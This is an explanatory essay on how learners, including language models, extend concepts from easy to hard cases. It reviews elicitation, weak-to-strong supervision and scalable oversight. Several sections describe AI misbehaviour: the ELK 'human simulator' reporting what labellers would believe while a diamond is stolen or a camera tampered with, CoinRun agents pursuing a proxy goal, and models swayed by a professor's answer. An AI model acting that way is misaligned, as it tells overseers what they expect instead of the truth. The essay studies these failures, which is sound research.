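# Easy-to-hard generalisation of concepts in people and machines

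## What it means to extend a concept from easy cases to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation is how well a learner performs on hard cases of a concept after training only on easy ones. A concept here is a rule or category that the learner applies to cases, such as addition, truth, toxicity or the soundness of a proof. The learner may be a child doing sums, an adult looking at an unfamiliar dish, or a computer program such as a language model, which takes in text and produces more of it.

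Psychologists study generalisation broadly, which Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) define in *Unifying Principles of Generalization* as applying what one already knows to new situations. Machine-learning researchers have taken up the narrower question of generalising from easy cases to hard ones. For example, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model shown only school-level science questions and their answers will do well on college-level ones.

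### One set of sums, two rules

Suppose a learner sees only two-digit sums in which no column reaches ten, such as 23 + 45 = 68, 31 + 27 = 58 and 50 + 14 = 64. Ordinary addition, which carries a one to the next column whenever a column reaches ten, fits all of them. So does a simpler rule that adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each result. For 27 + 45, ordinary addition gives 72 and the simpler rule gives 62. More practice of the same sort would not help the learner choose between the rules, because they agree on every sum without a carry.

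Some pupils learn wrong rules and follow them consistently. Brown and Van Lehn describe diagnostic programs that analysed the work of thousands of students and produced a long list of precisely defined, systematic errors in column subtraction. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn calls these errors bugs, meaning small, local misconceptions, and notes that earlier studies had found a surprising variety of them.

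Something close to the carry-dropping rule also appears in neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions that language models are built on. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), a small network learned to add columns and to use a carried one as separate skills, and carrying lagged behind column addition during training. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes an experiment on a network that added four-digit numbers perfectly. With one block of the network removed, every sum that needed a carried one came out wrong at the digit where the one belonged, and adding the one by hand made it right again. At that digit, the network was still adding the column but dropping the carry.

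Philosophers had stated the general problem decades earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the version that Saul Kripke published in 1982. A person who has never worked with numbers of 57 or more answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer consistent with their past usage is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, which is a deeper question than how they will answer new sums, but the pupil faces the same gap between finite past cases and an unbounded rule.

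Nelson Goodman's version concerns evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody does so and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support two predictions about the first emerald examined after t, that it will be green and that it will be blue. Goodman answered that "green" takes precedence because people have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". He called this record of use entrenchment.

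A learner cannot avoid every wrong rule by ignoring deliberately bizarre ones like quus and grue, because some wrong rules are simple. In the carrying example, a learner that prefers simple rules might well settle on dropping the carry, since that makes the procedure shorter.

What decides between rules that fit equally well must then come from the learner. Machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias: whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Model Successor Functions*, distinguish the rules that fit the data from the smaller set that the learner also favours beforehand, and it is in the smaller set that learning ends up. A line of probability theory makes the point exact. Both rules predict every carry-free sum with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem

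P(carry | sums) / P(drop | sums) = P(carry) / P(drop)

and the odds after a thousand such sums are what they were before the first.

Learners differ a good deal in how well they extend a concept from easy cases to hard ones. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) tested a method that favours small networks as well as a good fit. From all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, the method produced a network that provably adds any two whole numbers. The 400 pairs include sums with carries, so the step here was from small numbers to large ones. The best conventional networks in the comparison scored at most 79.4% on the test sums. One kind of network can also learn some rules much better than others. Ordinary carrying is only one of several consistent ways to carry. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) trained separate networks to add under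 each possible carry rule in bases 3 to 5. They learned the rules that always carry the same value far better than most of those that carry several different values.

### How a language model learns from examples

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text during pretraining, including many sums with and without carries. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on inputs paired with correct outputs, such as "23 + 45" with "68".

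Two other methods leave the model unchanged. In in-context learning, a user writes a few solved sums above the new question, and these examples influence the model's answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. The probe may pick an answer to a question or detect some feature of the input. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes on the nineteenth and later layers of a language model detected almost perfectly whether a given column of a three-digit sum produced a carry. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

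In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. (Psychologists use the same term for trial-and-error learning in people and animals.) A short program can score answers to sums, but the score for an essay or a long proof often comes from a reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs.

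None of these methods solves the problem of the two rules by itself. A scoring program that checks only carry-free sums gives full marks to a learner that drops every carry. But the child in the example has never met carrying, whereas a language model fine-tuned on the same few sums was almost certainly pretrained on thousands of correct sums with carries. The easy examples may then only indicate which of the model's existing skills the task calls for. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. A correct answer to 27 + 45 after training on easy sums could come from either elicitation or new learning, and the two are hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone.

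### Four senses of "hard"

The word "hard" covers at least four different things in this literature.

A case may be hard because people cannot label it reliably. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people who have a PhD or are studying for one answer up to 40% of the questions in some sets of specialised physics questions incorrectly, even though each question has an objective answer.

A case may be hard because it takes more steps. For the pupil, 999 + 1 is harder than 27 + 45 because the carry has to pass through three columns. Chang and Bisk formalise this kind of difficulty as a series of increasingly hard domains, each produced from the one before by the same operation, much as each whole number comes from its predecessor. Difficulty may rise with the number of digits, moves in a search or empty cells in a Sudoku, where the puzzle gets harder although the grid stays the same size.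 Work on this kind of difficulty goes by many names, including length generalisation, algorithmic extrapolation and deep thinking, which partly explains why researchers using one name often miss results published under another.

A case may be hard because it is unlike the training cases. A pupil who has only seen sums in columns may not know how to add "twenty-three and forty-five" when it is given in words, even though it has no more digits than the sums they know and needs no carrying. Wu and colleagues report that people's tendency to extend a response from a known case to a new one drops exponentially with the psychological distance between the two.

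A case may also be hard because people dispute whether the concept applies at all. Many everyday categories have such cases, though sums do not. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone who has learned "sandwich" from paninis and subs will readily accept a grilled cheese but may hesitate over a hot dog. Whether a sarcastic remark counts as toxic can be similarly disputed. The physics question has an answer that people fail to find, but there may be no answer about the hot dog until someone decides on one, and a learner's accuracy then depends on whose decision the tester adopts. Hase and colleagues exclude such cases by counting disagreement among people as a sign of hardness only where those people agree that an objective solution exists.

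Findings about one sense of "hard" may not apply to another. Multiplying two thirty-digit numbers takes many steps by hand, but the product is easy to label because a calculator gives it immediately. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), networks trained on 20-digit sums did well on random 100-digit sums, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns. Anyone who measured hardness by the length of the numbers would have reported success. Random sums rarely contain such long carries, so the experimenters found the failure only because they tested for it.

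A problem can also be hard because it is unfamiliar rather than because it takes many steps. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports on language models trained on 802 small problems, each equivalent to a graph with at most 14 nodes and links in total. Moving to another representation of the same procedure was harder for them than moving to larger problems in the familiar one. It also matters whether difficulty is measured for people or for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models and found that it bore little relation to most human measures, including school grade.

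### The standard experiment

Most experiments on language models in this field share a design that Hase and colleagues describe. Researchers choose a hardness measure, which is any score that sorts cases into easy and hard, then train a model on only the easy cases and test it on the hard ones. For a set of arithmetic word problems, Hase and colleagues used the number of steps in a human solution, counting two or three steps as easy, four or five as medium, and six to eleven as hard.

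The resulting score is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with two other scores from the same model. The zero-shot baseline is the model's score on the hard cases with no examples and no further training. The hard-trained comparison is its score after training on labelled hard cases. Researchers need the baseline because a high score might reflect only what the model learned in pretraining. They also need the hard-trained comparison, since they might otherwise blame easy examples for a low score that training on hard cases would not have raised either. The three scores together give the supervision gap recovered, which is the share of the gain from hard training data that easy training data also delivers.

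For a fair comparison, both kinds of training need the same number of examples. Hard examples are scarce, so Hase and colleagues limited themselves to 160 training examples for fine-tuning and probes, and to eight or ten for in-context learning. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of training data. On the sums, this design would give a clear result, because a learner that had found ordinary addition would get every carrying sum right and one that dropped carries would get every one wrong.

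Real tasks are rarely so clean, and an extra control can change how we interpret a result. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a language model to spot breaches of coding rules that an automatic checker can detect, then tested it on harder rules using hand-selected cases. Each training example stated the rule to check. When a general request to find quality problems replaced these statements in the same 50,000 examples, the model scored zero on the hard rules under strict marking. So the transfer depended on telling the model which rule to apply. The pupil with the carry-free sums isn't told the rule and must infer it from the cases.

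### Where the labels run out

Easy-to-hard generalisation matters in practice because training works best with correct labels, and these become slower and more expensive to produce, and less reliable, as cases get harder. One collection that Hase and colleagues used has 1,143 high-school science and mathematics questions but only 603 at college level. Nobody can label the hardest cases, such as open scientific questions. The scalable oversight problem is how to give a model a useful training signal when people struggle to judge its outputs. Easy-to-hard generalisation is one possible way around it, in which people label the cases they can and rely on the learner to extend the concept to harder ones.

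The standard experiment cannot test that hope directly. Researchers can score a model on hard cases only if they already have the answers, so, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, their hard questions are ones that people had managed to label. They also could not rule out that some of the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. Extending the results from solved hard cases to unsolved ones is itself a generalisation from easier to harder.

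There are four competing views on when a concept learned from easy cases extends correctly to hard ones. The first is that easy examples are enough, because a pretrained model already has most of what the hard cases require and easy examples bring it out. The second is that easy examples don't determine how to handle hard cases, so the result depends on the learner's inductive bias. For example, sums that never require carrying don't determine whether a learner will carry the one in sums that do. The third is that a learner must master each level of difficulty before it can learn from the next. The fourth is that training should copy how people learn concepts, since people often infer the right rule from a few simple cases.

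## The view that easy examples are enough

The first view is that easy examples are enough because a language model was trained on hard problems before anyone fine-tuned it. Its training text includes textbooks, lecture notes and forum threads that contain both easy and hard problems, often with solutions, so it may already be able to answer a college-level physics question. But the question alone doesn't indicate that a correct answer should come next, since on the internet a wrong answer, a joke or another question can follow just as easily. A few easy questions paired with correct answers are enough to indicate this.

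On this account, the learner already knows the concept, and the easy examples only show which task to do. The learner is more like an accountant than a pupil who has only seen sums without carrying. Given three such sums with their answers, and a fourth that needs carrying and has its answer left blank, the accountant can tell from the examples that the task is addition, and already knows how to carry.

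Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model that can write complicated programs, for example, should also be able to tell whether a program does what the user asked, so a supervisor only has to bring that ability out. Hase and colleagues propose the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that easy examples elicit knowledge and skills from a pretrained model in a way that hardly depends on how hard the questions are. They suggest that training may lead the model to answer from an internal representation of whether a statement is true, and that this representation could be the same for a third-grade fact and a college-level one.

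### School questions, college questions and trivia

Hase and colleagues tested the hypothesis on four public question sets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from US schools for grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14). MMLU-STEM-5 contains high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8k is the set of arithmetic word problems, which are not multiple-choice.

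They used seven hardness measures, though no set had all seven. Six describe the question as a person would meet it:

- the school grade
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the thinking skill required, on a five-point scale that runs from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument (Bloom's taxonomy)
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps

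For the seventh, minimum description length, Hase and colleagues fitted four models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to between 5 and 900 examples, and averaged the probability the models gave to the correct answer. A question with a low average counts as hard. This imitates a situation in which the labellers, here the small models, can't answer the questions that the strong model will face.

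For word count, character count and description length, easy questions were those below the 30th percentile and hard questions were those above the 70th. Hase and colleagues set the cut-offs for the other measures by hand. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but on almost every measure, models did worse on harder questions.

Most of the results come from Llama-2-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues repeated some experiments on the 7-billion and 13-billion versions and on other models of about the same size as Llama-2-70b. They trained with in-context learning, linear probes, and QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. On StrategyQA and GSM8k, the examples usually included written-out reasoning as well as answers.

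As a formula, the supervision gap recovered is

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

where "Easy" and "Hard" name the training, "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot baseline, and all three are accuracies on hard test questions. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training. Easy training has then delivered 8 of the 10 available points, a recovery of 80%.

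With in-context learning, Llama-2-70b recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap in every comparison shown here.

| Questions | Hardness measure | Easy | Hard | Gap recovered on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Thinking skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | School level | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
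| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | Solution steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals, and some are very wide. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so easy examples may have had no effect there. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.08 for both StrategyQA and MMLU-STEM-5, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

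The intervals are wide partly because the gap is often small. On ARC as a whole, Llama-2-70b scored 85.9% with no examples and 91.8% with ten, which left less than six points to recover. In the invented case above, lowering the easy-trained score by one point would cut the recovery from 80% to 70%. The evidence is stronger when the test covers every difficulty, because it then includes more questions. Recovery on these tests lies between 87% and 100%, and all six estimates differ clearly from zero.

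Recovery on MMLU-STEM-5 stayed near 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but recovery varied more across tasks. With QLoRA, it was lower on GSM8k than on the three other sets, where it stayed between 70% and 100%. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase said that the shortfall tends to grow when a model is given only short chains of reasoning and must produce long ones.

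Models also do worse when the difference in difficulty is larger. Hase and colleagues tested models on college questions after showing them school science questions from ARC. With in-context learning, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues warn that performance may begin to decline once training and test questions are far enough apart in difficulty. Some of this drop might have another cause, since the ARC examples also differ from the college questions in subject and style, and include no computer science.

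Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples teach only the format, such as picking one of four options. They used trivially simple questions in the same format, such as which of cheese, apples, carrots and bread is usually yellow. If only the format mattered, these should have worked as well as real school questions, but accuracy varied with the examples. Hase told Filan that the trivial questions explained about half of the effect, though the estimate is noisy. He thinks the examples both get the model to answer truthfully and indicate that the task is, say, biology.

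### When hard labels are expensive or wrong

If easy and hard examples elicit much the same thing, it makes sense to collect whichever kind is cheaper and more reliable. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes trained on 10 to 320 examples. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. On the same budget, easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

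Hase and colleagues then added errors to the labels, mislabelling hard examples at twice the rate of easy ones. On MMLU-STEM-5, easy examples became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible, given the estimates they cite that experts correctly answer 89.8% of MMLU questions but at most 72% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

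The two-to-one cost ratio has weaker support. Hase and colleagues justify it by the fact that MMLU-STEM-5 has about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but those counts don't measure what each question cost to collect. A higher true ratio would strengthen their case, and a ratio near one would remove the advantage.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor, and it labelled every example but got some wrong.

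The experiment has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it can do with good supervision, which gives the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. The metric is the performance gap recovered:

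(Student − Weak supervisor) / (Ceiling − Weak supervisor)

EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own experiments with this set-up, points out that a student would score 0 if it copied its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes.

This fraction looks much like Hase's but starts from a different baseline, so the two percentages should not be compared directly. Suppose the untrained model, the student and the ceiling score 50%, 58% and 60% as before, and the weak supervisor scores 40%. The performance gap recovered is 18/20, or 90%, compared with 80% for the supervision gap recovered. If training on the weak labels achieved nothing and the student stayed at 50%, Burns's metric would still be 50%, while Hase's would be zero. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained model as their baseline because they found that an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weaker one.

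Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, including questions of ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. A change to the training objective helped further. It replaces the supervisor's label with a blend,

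(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

so that the student can hold to a confident answer when the label disagrees. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short summary of the work, stresses that the student got hard problems right where the small model had failed.

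Chess puzzles gave mixed results. Recovery exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

Students did worst at reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best possible point raised recovery to 30–40%, but finding that point requires the correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

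Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. When Filan asked whether the science results would carry over to human values, Hase replied that the results might look worse for values, because pretraining may encourage learning facts about the world more than learning what people value. If so, the elicitation hypothesis is least secure for the judgements that reward models make.

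### How a wrong label differs from an easy one

The label on an easy example is always consistent with the right rule, whereas a wrong label is evidence against that rule. Easy examples may still fit other rules too. Sums that need no carrying, for instance, fit both ordinary addition and a rule that adds each column and never carries.

In the interview, Hase described a labeller who could produce either kind of training set by attaching a probability to each answer and knowing how reliable those probabilities are. If the labeller keeps only the confident answers, the result is clean labels on easy questions, as in Hase's own experiments. Keeping every answer covers the full range of questions, with most of the errors among the hard ones, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Hase suspects that clean labels are especially valuable.

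Wrong labels do more harm when the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When they flipped labels at random, the student did far better than the labels, because the errors had no pattern it could learn. When the errors came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce them and barely improved on its supervisor. In the most extreme version, every question came with a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, and average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training and from around 80% to 4.6% with the blended labels.

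In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. These students had not been pretrained to imitate small models, but language models do learn to predict what people write. Burns and colleagues therefore caution that human mistakes may be easy for a future model to reproduce, and that their results may be too optimistic about supervision by people.

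Wrong labels also make the length of training matter. With a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once, as it began to fit the errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of recovery on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and similarly concludes that the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels. Hase told Filan that with clean, easy examples, his team could train for as long as they liked and accuracy on hard questions kept going up. He considers the difference theoretically important because a method that finds the right rule only if someone stops it in time hasn't really identified that rule.

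### Skills the model may lack

Elicitation can only bring out skills a model already has. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data included science questions similar to some of those in the tests, which may have made the skills artificially easy to elicit. In one experiment without this problem, AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled photographs for DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the best student 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having met the labels in pretraining, as long as it has learned useful features.

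The clearest failure is in chess, where the labels were correct. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles and tested them on hard ones. They measured difficulty by Elo rating, which rises when strong players fail to solve a puzzle. Easy puzzles were rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, and hard puzzles above 2000. Training on easy puzzles improved results on puzzles harder than those in the training set, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did no better than with no training, and sometimes slightly worse. Hase described OpenAI's easy-to-hard results to Filan as quite positive. That description fits the language tasks, where large models often did well after training on easy examples, but not the hardest chess puzzles.

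A defender can answer that the models lacked the skill to solve hard puzzles, so there was nothing to elicit. The rating is also an imperfect guide, because it covers a puzzle's whole sequence of moves while the models had to predict only the first. But if the first answer is right, easy examples are enough only for skills the model already has. Hase accepts that limit. He distinguished between steering a model known to be competent and asking one for something truly novel, where neither the user nor the training data gives any reason to expect success. His results are encouraging for steering competent models, and he compared asking for something novel to older experiments in which neural networks often failed to combine familiar skills in new ways.

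### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work on newer models supports parts of the view. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on planning problems larger than those in training. But the near-zero or even negative transfer to other representations is hard to explain under the elicitation hypothesis. If the easy examples only indicated which procedure to use, changing the notation should matter little, at least when the model can handle both notations.

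*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) is relevant to whether easy examples are the best choice, as well as whether they work. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model attempts problems and learns from a teacher model's assessment of its attempts. One student trained only on the grade-school problems of GSM8k, and another only on problems rated above 8 on a nine-point difficulty scale. Both generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture. Since the hard set also fell short, the result favours variety and doesn't count against easy examples in particular.

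*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports better results on preferences, where Burns and colleagues had their poorest. A model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences about forum answers, then labelled the rest to train students with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A separate preference model compared each student's answers with those it gave before this training. It favoured the new answers 53.9% of the time after training on human labels, 55.8% after training on the small model's labels, and 56.6% when training also used the small model's confidence. The weak labels were at least as good as the human ones on this test, but all three figures are close to 50%, and the preference model might share the small model's biases.

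The gap between supervisor and student still matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when both have 7 billion parameters than when the supervisor has only 1.5 billion. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that existing methods, including direct training on weak labels, leave room for improvement, so low recovery doesn't prove that the student lacks the knowledge.

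*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the idea to a different concept, whether a model knows the answer to a question. A classifier trained to predict this on ARC alone also worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and GSM8k. But Kordi and colleagues found only limited generalisation from easy questions to hard ones.

### What the view predicts

The elicitation hypothesis is hard to disprove, because whenever training on easy examples fails, a defender can say that the model never had the concept. Testing the hypothesis requires some independent evidence that the model did have it.

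A few hard examples can help test this view. Ten college questions can't teach a model college physics, so if they raise its accuracy on other college questions, the model already had most of the ability. The view predicts that ten easy questions will then raise its accuracy by nearly as much. If they repeatedly failed to do so in tests large enough to give narrow intervals, that would count against the view. The comparison on ARC meets this standard fairly well and supports the view, but StrategyQA has too few hard questions to settle the matter. The chess experiment fine-tuned models on up to 50,000 puzzles, enough for training on hard puzzles to teach new skills, so it can't distinguish a failure to elicit an ability from the lack of one.

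The view also predicts that how easy the examples are should matter little. The fall from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples is evidence against the strictest version, unless the change of subject explains it. An experiment could settle this by varying difficulty within one subject and one style of question.

Hase and colleagues also recommend testing models on questions written after their pretraining data ends. A model would probably get fewer of these right, but easy examples should still produce most of the improvement that hard examples do. If that share fell sharply, the earlier results would be due more to remembered answers than to a concept that extends to hard cases.

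Finally, the model must pick out the intended concept from the others that fit the easy examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) suggests that easy-to-hard methods mostly follow whichever feature is most salient to the model, even when that feature isn't truth.

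## The view that easy examples leave the hard cases undetermined

The second view starts from what training measures. Supervised training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on labelled examples. If all the examples are easy, the quantity it reduces is

L(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where every xᵢ is an easy case

Here f is the rule the model currently follows, yᵢ is the label on case xᵢ, and the loss is larger the further the model's answer is from the label. L has no terms for hard cases, so two rules that give the same answer on every easy case have the same L, however much they disagree elsewhere. Developers often add a penalty, for instance on complicated rules, which can break the tie, but it doesn't depend on whether a rule gets the hard cases right.

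The argument generalises the case of the pupil who never learns to carry. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, attributes the inductive biases that decide between rules that fit the easy examples equally well to choices such as the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training data.

On this view, a model can still succeed on hard cases, but the easy examples can't be the whole explanation for its success.

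### What is true and what a labeller would say

For many concepts, a rival rule based on what people believe about the case is always available. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this rule by imagining an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would look just as good if a thief swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

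The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

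Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. In training, the person's conclusion is always correct, so the two reporters have identical loss. If a sophisticated plan then removes the diamond while the video still shows it in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

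Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose labellers are right on 99% of easy cases, would be right on only 60% of hard ones, and make mistakes in a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose also that the model can answer every case correctly. On 10,000 easy cases, a rule that gives the true answer matches 9,900 labels, and a rule that gives the labellers' answer matches all 10,000. Training therefore favours the imitating rule, even though it would get 40% of hard cases wrong. A test on fresh easy cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same people would label them and the imitating rule would again score higher.

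The figures depend on the mistakes being predictable. Random mistakes, like the flipped labels that Burns and colleagues tried, would give the imitating rule no advantage. Discarding every doubtful label also removes the one-point advantage, but it only returns the rules to a tie.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene, and they don't claim that the reporter would probably become a human simulator. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one coherent way it could fail. Experiments would be needed to find out how often such failures happen.

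### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, systems learn from scores instead of labels, but the same gap appears. The classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used small neural networks that learned to play simple video games from scratch. In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward on every level.

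When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but no longer pursued the intended goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent stops acting sensibly.

An agent that always runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

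Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where a mouse must find some cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. Heading for the exact corner then didn't always earn the reward, so the evidence favoured heading for the cheese. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. An inductive bias can evidently outweigh some contrary evidence, as well as decide between rules that fit the evidence equally well.

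In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines.

A moved coin is hard only because it differs from the training cases, and reaching it takes no more steps. These networks also began with no knowledge of coins or mazes, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about truth, arithmetic and instructions. CoinRun shows that the failure can happen, but tests on pretrained models are better evidence of how often to expect it.

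### Truth against more salient features

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) reports one such test. Researchers trained a linear probe on easy labelled statements comparing the sizes of numbers, then used it to judge harder material in which some other feature competed with truth. They also tested prompting and several probes that use no labels. The tests of competing features used Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained open model with 8 billion parameters.

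The first material came from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the better one. The researchers then attached a cue to one of the two solutions at random, so the cue carried no information about which was right. There were three versions:

- In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
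- In the punctuation version, the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- In the tense version, the chosen solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

The researchers explain the result by salience, meaning how readily a model picks out a feature when several could explain the examples. They hypothesise that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they don't measure salience separately, so calling this cue more salient comes close to restating that it did the most damage. The model may also still be judging truth, and giving weight to the professor's answer because such answers are usually good evidence outside the experiment, even though they are worthless as evidence within it.

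The innocent explanation fits the next test less well. LIAR is a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed the political labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still agreed better with the political labels than with the factual ones for every method except ensembles, which combine many probes that use no labels. A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether many of these statements are true, which could explain poor accuracy on the facts but not why the answers followed political leaning instead.

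Toxicity replaced the intended concept in a similar way in another test. The researchers asked whether each comment in a set from news sites was sexually explicit. With one exception, the methods' answers matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

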